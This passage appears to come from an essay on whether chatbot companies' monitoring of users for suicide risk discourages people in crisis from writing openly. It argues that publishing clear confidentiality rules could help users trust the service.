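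Monitoring plausibly silences some people in crisis, but nobody knows how many. None of these studies compared what chatbot users wrote when told that staff might read their messages with what others wrote when told nothing. If a fifth of people in crisis stopped writing openly, the hypothetical detector would find 1,080 people per million users instead of 1,350. Those who went silent would also no longer see a helpline banner. The company might not notice, because it would look as if fewer users were in crisis.

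*A Matter of Trust* reports that even a brief conversation about confidentiality appears to make teenagers more willing to discuss sensitive subjects with mental health professionals. A chatbot could similarly explain who might read a message about suicide, what would lead them to contact someone else, and whether the user would hear about it first. OpenAI already warns users that it may notify a trusted contact. A company could test whether a clear explanation makes people more open, but it would first have to decide on rules it was willing to publish.
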